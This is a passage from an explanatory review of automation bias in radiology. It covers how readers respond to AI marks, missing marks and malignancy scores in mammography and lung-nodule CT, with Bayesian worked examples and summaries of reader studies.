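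Readers using the software recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, compared with an average of 76% in the earlier trial. To find out whether difficult cases explained the result, the researchers asked 19 other readers to read the same films without the software. These readers recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

| Cases | Correct decisions with software | Correct decisions without software |
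|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, with false marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

The difference was greatest for cancers without any marks, where correct decisions fell from 46% without software to 21% with it. Some of this difference may have come from differences between the two groups of readers. The researchers planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers to the groups at random. The group without software also did better on correctly marked cancers, by 9 percentage points, and recalled more healthy women. Chance could explain the 9 points, but perhaps this group was more willing to recall women in general. If that also added 9 points on unmarked cancers, the absence of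 marks would account for about 16 of the 25 points there.

Six experienced readers then reviewed the cancers, knowing where each one was. The researchers judged from their comments that six cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those six, the figures for unmarked cancers were 33% with software and 54% without, so invisible cancers don't explain the result.

Alberdi and colleagues suspected that both kinds of miss had occurred. Their evidence for the second kind came from the earlier trial, in which 50 readers read 180 cases both with and without the software. Readers who were unsure about a normal case without the software tended to move closer to "no recall" with it. They seem to have taken the absence of marks as reassurance, which did no harm in these cases because the women were healthy.

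The readers had little idea how badly the software was doing. Only ten of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of those ten thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

### Wrong categories

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested a different kind of output, a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Twenty-seven radiologists used the scale to rate 50 mammograms, each shown with a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

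| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, and the very experienced radiologists did better than the others only when it was wrong. A department that tested its readers mainly on cases the software got right would therefore learn little about how well each of them handles its errors. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, with an average bias score of 4.0, compared with 2.4 and 1.2 for the other two groups.

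The drop of up to 60 percentage points overstates the harm. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram they rated, so the drop reflects both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. They could also choose the wrong category without missing a cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated and that the figures can't be applied directly to practice.

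### What the eyes do

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked readers' eyes to see whether wrong software output also changes how they search an image. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without software, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial program. The program had correctly marked 26 cancers and missed 14. It had put false marks on 14 normal mammograms and left the other six unmarked.

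On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the software (about ten cancers) to 39% with it (between five and six). Unlike Alberdi and colleagues, the researchers tested the same readers with and without the software, so differences between two groups of readers can't explain the fall. But everyone read without the software first, and no group read twice without it. The fall could therefore also have come from readers becoming less inclined to recall women by the second round.

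The results on normal mammograms with false marks fit that possibility. Specificity there rose from 21% to 39%, so readers raised fewer false alarms when they saw the false marks. The scores beside the marks could also explain the rise. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the software displayed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had reported something suspicious without the software, and only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them despite the marks.

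Readers' gaze changed much less than their accuracy. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes) per second with software and 0.47 without. On normal mammograms with false marks, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the researchers concluded that readers searched less when the software failed to highlight the right area, and so missed lesions. This may be part of the explanation, but the fixation rate fell by only 6%, while readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had found alone. It seems more likely that they looked at many of these cancers and judged that they weren't cancer. A fixation rate averaged over the whole image can't settle the question because it doesn't show whether readers looked at the cancer.

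Software does not always narrow the search. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an earlier study by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, in which radiologists reading mammograms with AI support spent more time on the areas the AI flagged and less on the rest of the breast. But when Matsumoto and colleagues showed boxes on chest radiographs, the three radiologists took longer and looked at more of the lung. The effect probably depends on the image and the display, so the mammography results on gaze may not hold for lung nodules.

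### What silence is worth

If the software reliably marks a certain kind of nodule, a radiologist can treat the absence of a mark as evidence that a spot is something else.

Suppose a radiologist notices a spot and thinks there is a 60% chance that it is a nodule, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The software marks 90% of nodules like this one, so it leaves 10% unmarked. It also leaves 85% of similar-looking normal places unmarked. The likelihood ratio for a missing mark is therefore 10 divided by 85, or about 0.12. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.12 gives odds of 0.18, or a probability of about 15%. The radiologist would have good reason to doubt the finding, but 15% may still be too high to dismiss it.

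If the software finds only 50% of nodules of that type, it leaves the other 50% unmarked, and it still leaves 85% of the normal places unmarked. The likelihood ratio is now about 0.59. The odds fall only to 0.88, a probability of about 47%, so the radiologist should be almost as suspicious as before.

The overall sensitivity in a manufacturer's brochure can't be used for this calculation if it comes mainly from other kinds of nodule. The 85% also can't be a figure for the whole lung, because most of the lung looks nothing like a nodule and the software leaves nearly all of it unmarked. False marks are more likely in places that have already made a radiologist suspicious, so the software will leave a smaller share of those places unmarked.

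### Nodules that current software misses

The software's clearest weakness is faint nodules. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying a Critical Blind Spot*, ran two commercial programs on CT scans from 150 patients at two hospitals, with one reference nodule per patient. The programs missed 12.7% and 14.7% of the nodules. At the first hospital, 12 of the first program's 13 misses and 11 of the second's 14 were ground-glass (non-solid) nodules. At the second hospital, where 17 of the 50 nodules were ground-glass, the programs missed six and eight nodules, so they found at least 65% and 53% of the ground-glass nodules there.

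The researchers describe a blind spot at a density of about −730 Hounsfield units, on the CT scale where air is −1,000 and water is 0. But they measured density only for the nodules that the programs missed, not for the ground-glass nodules that the programs found, so we can't tell how often the programs fail at that density. One program's version dated from 2019, so newer software may do better.

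Slice spacing also affects whether a CT program finds a small nodule. *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity* (2026) reports that a research program found 92.4% of nodules when the spacing was less than half the nodule's diameter, but 61.4% when it was at least the full diameter. With slices 5 mm apart, sensitivity varied by up to 17.6 percentage points depending on where the nodule lay between them. A radiologist can check the slice spacing but has no simple way to allow for the nodule's position between slices.

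The table applies these figures to the radiologist who starts at 60%. It assumes that the software leaves 85% of similar-looking normal places unmarked in every case, a figure none of the studies measured. The last row uses *A Systematic Review*, which cites a study in which software found 45% of nodules under 1 cm on chest radiographs and human readers found 25%.

| Type of nodule | Share the software finds | 60% falls to |
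|---|---|---|
| CT, more than twice as wide as the slice spacing | 92.4% | 12% |
| CT, ground-glass, first program | At least 65% | 38% or less |
| CT, no wider than the slice spacing | 61.4% | 41% |
| CT, ground-glass, second program | At least 53% | 45% or less |
| Chest radiograph, under 1 cm | 45% | 49% |

A nodule's position also affects whether software finds it. Both programs that Liang and colleagues tested missed a nodule attached to the lung's lining, and one missed a solid nodule inside a bronchus. A nodule touching the chest wall can fall outside the software's outline of the lung. *Validation of a commercially available CAD-system for lung nodule detection and characterization*, which tested another commercial program, identifies the fissure, the fold between two lobes, as a place where nodules are missed. That program found 81.4% of 183 nodules, while a human reader found 90.2%.

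How well software detects large nodules depends on the program. *Tri-Reader* (2026) compares freely available research programs on 419 screening CT scans with 651 nodules. Most of the nodules that only the Tri-Reader program missed were under 6 mm. Another program was the only one to miss 13 nodules, which averaged 14.6 mm, with the largest at 35 mm. A radiologist who has found a large lesion should not dismiss it because the screen shows no mark, and should check whether the software has given it another label. *Navigating the Spectrum* mentions nodules that the software classed as pneumonia.

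Some of these misses matter less than others. Liang and colleagues note that ground-glass nodules of 5 mm or less often grow very little, while persistent ones have a high chance of being malignant. The absence of a mark doesn't help distinguish the two, because the software may miss either. Before withdrawing an unmarked finding, a radiologist should ask whether the software normally marks such nodules on similar scans and in the same part of the lung.

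### Why radiologists dismiss marks but trust silence

A correct belief that the software marks too much and misses little can lead radiologists both to dismiss most of its useful marks and to give up their own findings when it makes no mark. *External validation of the performance of commercially available deep-learning-based lung nodule detection* tested such a program on Japanese screening CTs. The program found 96% of the nodules but made an average of seven false marks per scan, so only 24% of its marks were correct. A radiologist using it would be right to expect a nodule to be marked and any given mark to be false. Alberdi and colleagues suggested the same explanation for mammography, where the absence of a mark might be more informative than a mark.

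If this is correct, readers who have learned that the absence of marks is reliable would keep trusting it after it stops being reliable, as Alberdi and colleagues' readers did. In the earlier trial, each set of 60 cases contained one or two cancers without marks and between six and 11 normal cases without marks, so between 8% and 25% of unmarked cases were cancers. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases (33%) were cancers. The questionnaire suggests that at least some readers had not noticed the change.

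False marks should also do little harm to experienced readers who are used to them, but the evidence is mixed. On normal cases with false marks, readers did better with software in both Alberdi's and Taib's experiments, and the very experienced readers of brain scans were unaffected. But Dratsch's very experienced radiologists often followed wrong categories, and Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, found that a wrong "abnormal" label on a chest radiograph increased false alarms. In these last two experiments, the output was a judgement on the whole image, and the radiologists had reason to think the system accurate. Readers may weigh each kind of output by their experience of it or by its reputation, which would explain why they dismiss one of several marks on a scan but follow a single category.

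The explanation doesn't fit all the results. De Hoop and colleagues' software missed 39% of the cancers, so the absence of a mark was weak evidence against cancer, yet their readers withdrew 117 findings. Perhaps software also makes readers less willing to report doubtful findings in general, however reliable it is. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, a mammography experiment with a high proportion of cancers, AI support lowered sensitivity by 7% and raised specificity by 28%. Readers in Alberdi's and Taib's experiments shifted in the same direction. Such a shift would make readers reject more marks and withdraw more findings, and these experiments can't distinguish it from reasoned trust in the absence of a mark. A fairer test would be to tell some readers that the software misses half of all ground-glass nodules and see whether they keep more of their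 own ground-glass findings.

### How often would this happen in practice?

The main objection to these experiments is that the software makes far more errors in them than radiologists see at work. It missed 20 of 30 cancers in Alberdi's set and 14 of 40 in Taib's, and 12 of the 40 suggestions in Dratsch's experiment were wrong. In a screening programme, few people have cancer and good software misses few of those cancers. Gommers argues in RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms* that because AI often performs as well as radiologists on mammograms, the risk from its errors is relatively low.

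Results from real screening support her. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports a randomised trial with more than 105,000 women. Screening with AI support had a sensitivity of 80.5%, against 73.8% for the usual reading by two people, with the same specificity. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). If readers in this trial missed cancers because the software had not marked them, other gains more than made up for those misses.

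But the software's silence may have caused some misses even when the overall result is good, and the experiments may understate its effect on a single case. Readers can become more careful if they notice that software is often wrong, but they have little reason to when it is nearly always right. In visual search, people also miss a larger share of disease as it becomes rarer, according to Dr Wolfe, a Harvard professor of ophthalmology and radiology quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025).

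Some evidence also comes from cases that nobody had selected for the software's errors. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, re-analysed the earlier British trial, which had found no significant overall effect on sensitivity or specificity. They ranked the 50 readers by how well they told cancers from normal cases without software, and the 60 cancers by how many readers had missed them. Software raised the 44 less able readers' sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points, but lowered the six best readers' sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7).

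The result for the best readers is tentative because the sample was small, with six people and 15 cancers, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data. Some decline was also likely because these readers were picked for their high scores without software, and luck will have contributed to those scores. The researchers thought this effect was small, because readers' overall ability was only weakly related to their sensitivity. If the finding is real, the readers who are best at finding difficult cancers alone are also the ones whose performance suffers most when the software shows no marks.

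A rough calculation shows how the objection relates to the experiments. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people have cancer, and a radiologist working alone would find 70% of the cancers, including 70% of those the software misses. Software with a sensitivity of 90% marks 90 of the cancers. The radiologist alone would have missed 27 of these, and finds about five of them by accepting one useful mark in five, as de Hoop's readers did. The software leaves the other ten cancers unmarked. If the lack of a mark lowers the radiologist's sensitivity by 32 percentage points, as in Taib's experiment, the radiologist misses about three more of these ten than when working alone, and the net gain is about two cancers.

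If the software's sensitivity were 80%, the radiologist would still gain about five cancers but lose about six. On these assumptions, software has to find at least 84% of cancers before it helps the radiologist find more. If the radiologist accepted half of the useful marks instead of a fifth, 68% would be enough. The 32-point loss is the least reliable figure here because it comes from ten mammography readers with little experience of the software. The loss could be smaller or larger for radiologists who use lung software every day.

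## Combining a malignancy score with one's own estimate

A radiologist can accept or dismiss a mark, but has to combine a malignancy score with their own estimate. By the time the score appears, they have looked at the nodule and have some idea of how likely it is to be cancer. If the score gives a different likelihood, they have to decide how far to move towards it. They could calculate this exactly if they knew how much the score adds to what they have already seen, but they rarely have that number.

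### The rule and a worked case

The rule is the one for flags, with the radiologist's own estimate as the starting point:

odds after the score = radiologist's own odds × likelihood ratio of the score, given what the radiologist already saw.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a nodule has a 20% chance of being malignant, or odds of 1 to 4 (0.25). The software then gives a score that is six times as common among malignant nodules as among benign ones, so its likelihood ratio is 6. If the radiologist's estimate and the score are based on unrelated evidence, the new odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, or a probability of 60%.

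Researchers usually write the rule with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition and make it easy to describe a reader who gives the score too much or too little weight:

log-odds after the score = own log-odds + weight × log of the likelihood ratio.

If the radiologist gives the score a weight of 1, the log odds are −1.39 + 1.79 = 0.40, which is 60% again. A weight of one half gives −1.39 + 0.90 = −0.49, or 38%, which is the same as treating a likelihood ratio of 6 as if it were about 2.4.

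The percentage that software often shows already includes the share of malignant nodules in the data its developers used, so it is not a likelihood ratio. Suppose the software shows 60% and its percentages were accurate in those data. If half of the developers' nodules were malignant, the score raised the odds from 1:1 to 1.5:1, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If a tenth were malignant, it raised the odds from 1:9 to 1.5:1, a likelihood ratio of 13.5. A radiologist whose own estimate was 20% should move to 27% in the first case and 77% in the second. Averaging 20% and 60% would give 40% in both cases.

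### When the score repeats what the radiologist saw

The figure of 60% is right only if the radiologist's estimate and the software's score rest on unrelated evidence, but both come from the same scan. If the radiologist raised the estimate to 20% because the nodule has a spiky edge, and the software gave a high score partly because of the same edge, multiplying by 6 counts the edge twice. Among nodules that look like this to a radiologist, such a score might be only three times as common in malignant nodules as in benign ones. The correct odds would then be 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 43%.

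Treating two opinions as independent when they share evidence is called correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give an example of how large the resulting error can be. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and a program each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. The probability of disease is 6.5% after one flag and 83.1% after two independent flags, but it stays at 6.5% if the second flag merely repeats the first.

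In the worked case, a radiologist who ignores the overlap but gives the score half weight gets 38%, close to the correct 43%. The two mistakes nearly cancel, and a weight of 0.61 would cancel them exactly. But they cancel only for a certain amount of overlap. In the table, the radiologist's own estimate stays at 20% and the score's overall likelihood ratio stays at 6, while the amount the score adds to that estimate varies.

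| Likelihood ratio, given what the radiologist saw | Right answer | Full weight gives 60% | Half weight gives 38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (no shared evidence) | 60% | Correct | 22 points too low |
| 3 | 43% | 17 points too high | 5 points too low |
| 1 (the score adds nothing) | 20% | 40 points too high | 18 points too high |
| 0.5 | 11% | 49 points too high | 27 points too high |

In the last row, a fairly high score counts against cancer, even though such a score is generally a sign of it. This can happen if nodules with very spiky edges nearly always get extremely high scores, which makes a merely fairly high score mildly reassuring for a very spiky nodule. A radiologist who ignores the overlap will raise their estimate when they should lower it, and giving the score less weight only makes the mistake smaller.

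The offset also depends on whether the radiologist and the software agree. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analyse a reader and a program that each have several cues, some of them shared. If the two are equally good and share half of their cues, the best rule weights each one's evidence by two thirds, so it discounts the reader's own evidence as much as the program's.

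Suppose a nodule starts at even odds and both the radiologist's evidence and the software's favour cancer by 6 to 1. The correct probability of cancer in this model is 92%, and a radiologist who gives their own evidence full weight and the software's half weight gets 94%. If the radiologist's evidence is instead 6 to 1 against cancer, the correct probability is 50%, but the same radiologist gets 29%. Underweighting the score does little harm when it confirms the radiologist's opinion, but can do a lot when it contradicts that opinion, which is when the score is most likely to prevent a mistake.

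### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Evidence on how radiologists combine a software score with their own estimate comes mainly from chest radiographs, and from findings other than nodules. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read the radiographs of 324 past patients of a Californian hospital. For each finding, the radiologist moved a slider to show how likely it was and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers airspace opacity (an abnormally white area of lung) and abnormalities of the heart or mediastinum.

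The radiologists read radiographs in four conditions: with no other information, with the software's probabilities, with the patient's history, or with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the software used. In one group, 159 radiologists each read radiographs from 60 patients, 15 in each condition. Another 33 read radiographs from 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read radiographs from 50 patients without the software and then again with it. The last two groups show how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changes when the radiologist sees the software's probabilities.

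Five chest radiologists with at least ten years' experience, who also had the patient's history, set the correct answers. A finding counted as present if their average probability was above 50%. By this standard, the software had an area under the ROC curve of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists it was compared with. Combining its estimates with theirs in the best way would have given an area of 0.88.

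When the radiologists could see the software's figures, their own probabilities were 18.3% closer to those figures but, on average, no closer to the experts' answer, and they took 4% longer. The patient's history brought them 4.0% closer to the experts' answer, a modest but statistically significant gain. This fits the rule, because a history of fever or a blood result adds information that is not in the image, so radiologists are less likely to count the same evidence twice.

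The average effect includes both gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the software when it gave a finding a probability below 20%, and worse when it gave a mid-range probability. Those who had been unsure without the software also did better with it, while those who had been confident that the finding was absent did worse. Radiologists who correctly combined the software's score with their own estimate would not lose accuracy, on average, at any score, because they could always leave their estimate unchanged.

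### Estimating the two mistakes

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared their answers with those of an ideal reader who had the same information. They trained a statistical model to predict the experts' answer from both a radiologist's unaided probabilities and the software's figures. The difference between the model's odds and the radiologist's unaided odds measures how much the software added to the radiologist's own assessment in that case. They also calculated how much evidence the software's figure would give someone who had not seen the image. They then estimated the weights on the software's evidence and the radiologist's own opinion that best reproduced the probabilities the radiologists gave when using the software.

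| What the radiologist is assumed to allow for | Weight on software | Weight on own opinion | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0.26 | 0.88 | 3.25 |
| Overlap on the finding in question | 0.25 | 1.00 | 32.22 |
| Overlap on this and other findings | 0.53 | 1.02 | 29.27 |

A lower value in the misfit column means that the model describes the data better. The first version fits by far the best, so the radiologists seem to have treated the software's figures as independent of their own opinion, but given them only about a quarter of the weight that independent figures would deserve. In the worked case, a radiologist with these weights would move from 20% to 32%, well short of 43%, so the underweighting there more than cancels the double counting.

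Underweighting alone can't explain the losses. A reader who gives the score too little weight moves in the right direction but not far enough, and so never changes a decision from right to wrong by the ideal reader's standard. A reader who double counts can go too far or move the wrong way. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the cases by what their theory predicted for a reader who double counts. In 25.1% of cases, the theory predicted that the software would help, and the radiologists' probabilities came 9.5 percentage points closer to the experts' answer. In 22.5%, it predicted a move in the wrong direction, and the radiologists' probabilities ended up 4.2 points further away. In the other 52.4%, either result was possible under the theory, and the probabilities ended up 3.2 points further away. Weighted by their shares of cases, these changes nearly cancel out, which is why the average effect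 was so small.

The researchers also considered whether radiologists raise their estimates when the software gives a higher figure but refuse to lower them when it gives a lower one, perhaps for fear of being sued over a missed finding. The data don't fit this, because the radiologists lowered their estimates when the software was confident that a finding was absent.

### How firm are the estimates?

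The conclusion that radiologists gave the software too little weight is the firmer of the two, because it holds in all three versions of the model. The size of the effect is less certain, because the weight doubles to 0.53 if radiologists did allow for the overlap. Even the best-fitting model describes only typical behaviour, and 48% of the radiologists improved with the software.

The conclusion about overlap depends more on the method, which assumes that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything that the radiologist and the software both took from the image. A slider position is a crude summary of what the radiologist saw, and any shared evidence it leaves out could distort the estimates. Radiologists also give somewhat different answers when they read the same image twice, so part of an apparent reaction to the software is chance. Agarwal and colleagues corrected for this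 with other radiologists' readings of the same patients, which changed the size of the estimates but not the main result. They did not register this part of the analysis in advance.

One of the paper's several versions, the working paper *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, revised November 2025), used a different statistical method to estimate the ideal reader's answer and reached the same two conclusions. Its publisher, the National Bureau of Economic Research, notes that its working papers have not been peer-reviewed. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), by other researchers, reports an experiment in which people received recommendations rather than probabilities. It also re-analyzes the same radiologists' answers and finds suggestive evidence of two of the patterns seen in that experiment, but notes that it is harder to tell when advice contradicts the reader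 if the advice is a probability.

A more basic objection is that the five experts may be wrong, in which case a radiologist who rightly disagreed with them would count as mistaken. Middling software figures may also be most common in cases where the experts were unsure, but the results were similar when the researchers kept only the cases with a clear expert answer. For lung nodules, pathology could provide a better standard. The radiologists were also new to this program. They had seen its output for 50 example patients before they started, and months of daily use might change how much weight they give its score and their own estimate.

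### Should a case go to the radiologist or to the software?

Agarwal and colleagues argue from these results that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the two sources better, most cases should go either to the software alone or to a radiologist who does not see its output. They calculated the best choice for airspace opacity at different costs of a missed finding, with a radiologist's reading costing $10. If a miss costs less than about $100, nearly every case should go to the software alone. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should work without the software.

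Given its assumptions, the calculation compares the options fairly, but it covers only one finding at a time. Even if software has decided whether a radiograph shows airspace opacity, somebody still has to check the image for a broken rib or a nodule, so the hospital may not save the $10. The objection is stronger for malignancy scores on CT, because a radiologist has usually found and measured the nodule already, and letting software decide alone would save little time. The researchers also mention that radiologists might behave differently if they knew that software had already removed the clear cases.

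The recommendation depends on radiologists continuing to make these mistakes. If they combined the evidence correctly, the share of cases that should go to a radiologist with the software would rise sharply once a miss cost more than $100. Alternatively, a program could combine the malignancy score with the radiologist's estimate after the radiologist enters it, although radiologists might then change what they enter.

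### When better software makes a reader worse

Amin and colleagues' theory explains how accurate software can make a reader less accurate. They measure overlap as the share of the software's cues that the reader already has. They judge the reader's and the software's estimates by their precision, which is higher when the estimates cluster more tightly around the truth. The reader in their model knows how precise both estimates are but treats them as independent, and so counts the shared cues twice. If less than half of the software's cues overlap with the reader's, the software always helps. If more than half do, weak software harms the reader, because the little it adds doesn't make up for the double counting.

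The table shows the average squared errors given by their formulas for an overlap of 70%, so lower is better. The reader's own evidence and the background knowledge about such cases each have a precision of 1. A reader working without software has an error of 0.500.

| Precision of the software | Reader who neglects the overlap | Reader who allows for it | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.512 | 0.486 | 0.667 |
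| 1.0 | 0.489 | 0.459 | 0.500 |
| 1.3 | 0.470 | 0.431 | 0.435 |

The reader who neglects the overlap does worse with the weakest program than without software. With a program as precise as the reader, this reader does better than either the software or the reader alone. With the strongest program, this reader improves further but does worse than the software alone. The reader who allows for the overlap has the lowest error in every row. Amin and colleagues conclude that if software keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, software alone will eventually outperform the assisted reader. They suggest training software to predict what people miss, which would reduce the overlap.

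This reader gives the software full weight, whereas Agarwal's radiologists gave it about a quarter. Kong and colleagues added such a weight to the theory and found that weak software reduces the share of correct decisions only if the overlap is greater than one minus half the weight. That limit is 50% at full weight, 75% at half weight and 87% at a weight of 0.26. Underweighting therefore protects readers from weak software that mostly repeats what they know, but it also means they gain less from strong software. With an overlap of 50%, software alone outperforms a reader who gives it full weight once it is 1.62 times as capable as the reader on the theory's scale, or 1.41 times for a reader who gives it half weight.

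Kong and colleagues tested the theory on people answering school and university quiz questions with a chatbot, and estimated a weight of 0.285. The overlap was small, at 7% for the stronger chatbot and 13% for the weaker one, so double counting can't have hurt these people's accuracy much. They followed the stronger chatbot in 70% of disagreements. A simulated rule based on their stated confidence and the chatbot's accuracy on each question followed it in 92%, and was right 2.6 percentage points more often. For the weaker chatbot, a similar rule did 1.4 points worse than the people, perhaps because the people could judge the chatbot's reasoning. A radiologist and a program that look at the same image probably share far more evidence than this. Applying the rule to lung nodules requires knowing how much they share, which none of these studies measured.

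### Malignancy scores for nodules on CT

For nodules, a malignancy score and a radiologist's own estimate probably rely on much of the same evidence. *DeepFAN, a transformer-based deep learning model for human-artificial intelligence collaborative assessment* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program with one part trained to recognise spiky edges, a lobed outline and density, which radiologists also use. Spiky edges and a lobed outline were each associated with more than four times the odds of the program calling a nodule malignant. Another part analyses the lung around the nodule, where it may pick up evidence that a radiologist would not.

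The researchers tested the software with 12 radiologists who had one to five years' experience. The CT scans came from 400 patients with 463 nodules, 241 of them malignant. Each radiologist read all the scans once with the software and once without, four weeks apart, and half used the software first. A handbook showed where the nodules were, so the radiologists only had to rate each one from 1 (surely benign) to 10 (surely malignant). The software showed only the label "benign" or "malignant", not a score.

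| | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with software | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 69.3% | 76.9% | 95.0% |
| Specificity | 60.5% | 73.1% | 85.1% |
| Accuracy | 65.1% | 75.1% | About 90% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.667 | 0.776 | 0.954 |

The radiologists' accuracy rose by 10.0 percentage points, their sensitivity by 7.6 and their specificity by 12.6. These are large gains, but copying the label would have raised their accuracy by about 25 points. On the trial's figures, a "malignant" label had a likelihood ratio of about 6, like the score in the worked case, and a "benign" label about 1/17. The radiologists appear to have given the labels much less weight than these ratios warrant.

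The radiologists had little reason to give the software's labels more weight, because the researchers did not tell them how accurate it was. They also did not know that about half of the nodules were malignant. The trial therefore shows what radiologists do with a label of unknown value, and a department that told its radiologists how the software had performed might get a different result. The radiologists also could not see the patient's history, which would have given them a good reason to hold on to their own opinion. In practice, they would know about a patient's smoking or an earlier cancer, and they would lose the benefit of that knowledge if they copied the software.

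With the software, the radiologists corrected their answers for 43% of the benign nodules they had called malignant and 41% of the malignant nodules they had called benign. The final error rates imply that they also changed about 7% of their correct answers to wrong ones. Some changes in both directions would have occurred without the software, because a radiologist who rereads a scan four weeks later does not always give the same answer. The benefit varied widely between radiologists.

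Radiologists' confident judgements of cancer were more often correct with the software, but it had less effect on their confident judgements that a nodule was benign. Among nodules that radiologists rated 10, the share that were malignant rose from 85% without the software to 97% with it. Among those rated 1, the share that were benign rose from 84% to 86%. Even with the software, about one in seven of the nodules that radiologists considered most clearly benign was malignant, although this share would be much lower in a group of patients with fewer cancers.

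Even with the software, the radiologists did badly on the hardest nodules. On the nodules that fewer than a third of them had classified correctly alone, their area under the curve rose from 0.113 to only 0.229, while the software alone scored 0.644. The unaided figure is extremely low partly because the researchers selected nodules that most of the radiologists had misclassified. Zhu and colleagues report that radiologists tended to reject correct labels on benign nodules that looked malignant. Underweighting the software's score does the most harm in this kind of disagreement.

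The sample limits how far these results apply. All of the patients had undergone surgery, and the researchers left out some malignant cases to make the numbers of benign and malignant nodules nearly equal. Several of the researchers work for Deepwise, the company that owns the software. The research team also ran the program without radiologists on 17,892 nodules from an American screening trial, of which 6% were malignant. The program was still accurate, but only 35.6% of the nodules it labeled malignant were malignant.

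### Did the patients' management change?

A better estimate helps a patient only if it changes their care. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the software may reduce unnecessary follow-up, but they did not measure this or ask the radiologists what they would recommend. All 222 benign nodules had led to an operation, so it would have been useful to know how many of those patients the radiologists would have spared surgery after seeing the label.

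In an earlier reader study, *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Assessment of Indeterminate Pulmonary Nodules Detected with CT*, Kim, Oke and colleagues (2022) had six radiologists and six lung physicians assess 300 nodules, half of which were malignant. The readers estimated the risk of cancer and chose between no action, a follow-up scan and a diagnostic procedure, first without the software's score and then with it. Their average area under the curve rose from 0.82 to 0.89. Agreement between readers on whether the risk was below 5% rose from 0.50 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but agreement on what to do rose only from 0.44 to 0.52. The recommendations therefore changed as well, though apparently less than the estimates. As Zhu and colleagues point out, there was no interval between the two readings, so the readers' first answers may have influenced their second.

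In *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists' Assessment*, a 2023 systematic review of CT studies, Ewals, van der Wulp and colleagues found that AI assistance generally improved radiologists' sensitivity, specificity and area under the curve when judging malignancy. They called for more research on how such software affects follow-up recommendations.

In the worked case, the estimate can change without changing the decision. Kim and colleagues divided the risk of cancer into three groups, with limits at 5% and 65%. The radiologist who began at 20% could move to 38%, 43% or 60% and stay in the middle group, so a mistake about weight or overlap might not affect the patient. A reassuring score could matter more, because a likelihood ratio of one sixth would lower the estimate from 20% to 4%, which is below the lower limit. If the radiologist gave the score half weight,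 the estimate would fall only to 9%, and the patient would probably still have further scans. But if the score mostly reflected what the radiologist had already seen and its true likelihood ratio was one third, the correct estimate would be 8%, and those scans would be justified.

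## Setting the software up: how sensitive it is and when its output appears

Before a radiologist opens a scan, the manufacturer or the hospital has chosen the software's threshold for showing a mark and when its output will appear. The output can appear after the radiologist's own reading, during it, only where the radiologist asks for it, or before any radiologist has seen the scan. A threshold that works well with one timing can do harm with another.

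### How many false marks an extra nodule costs

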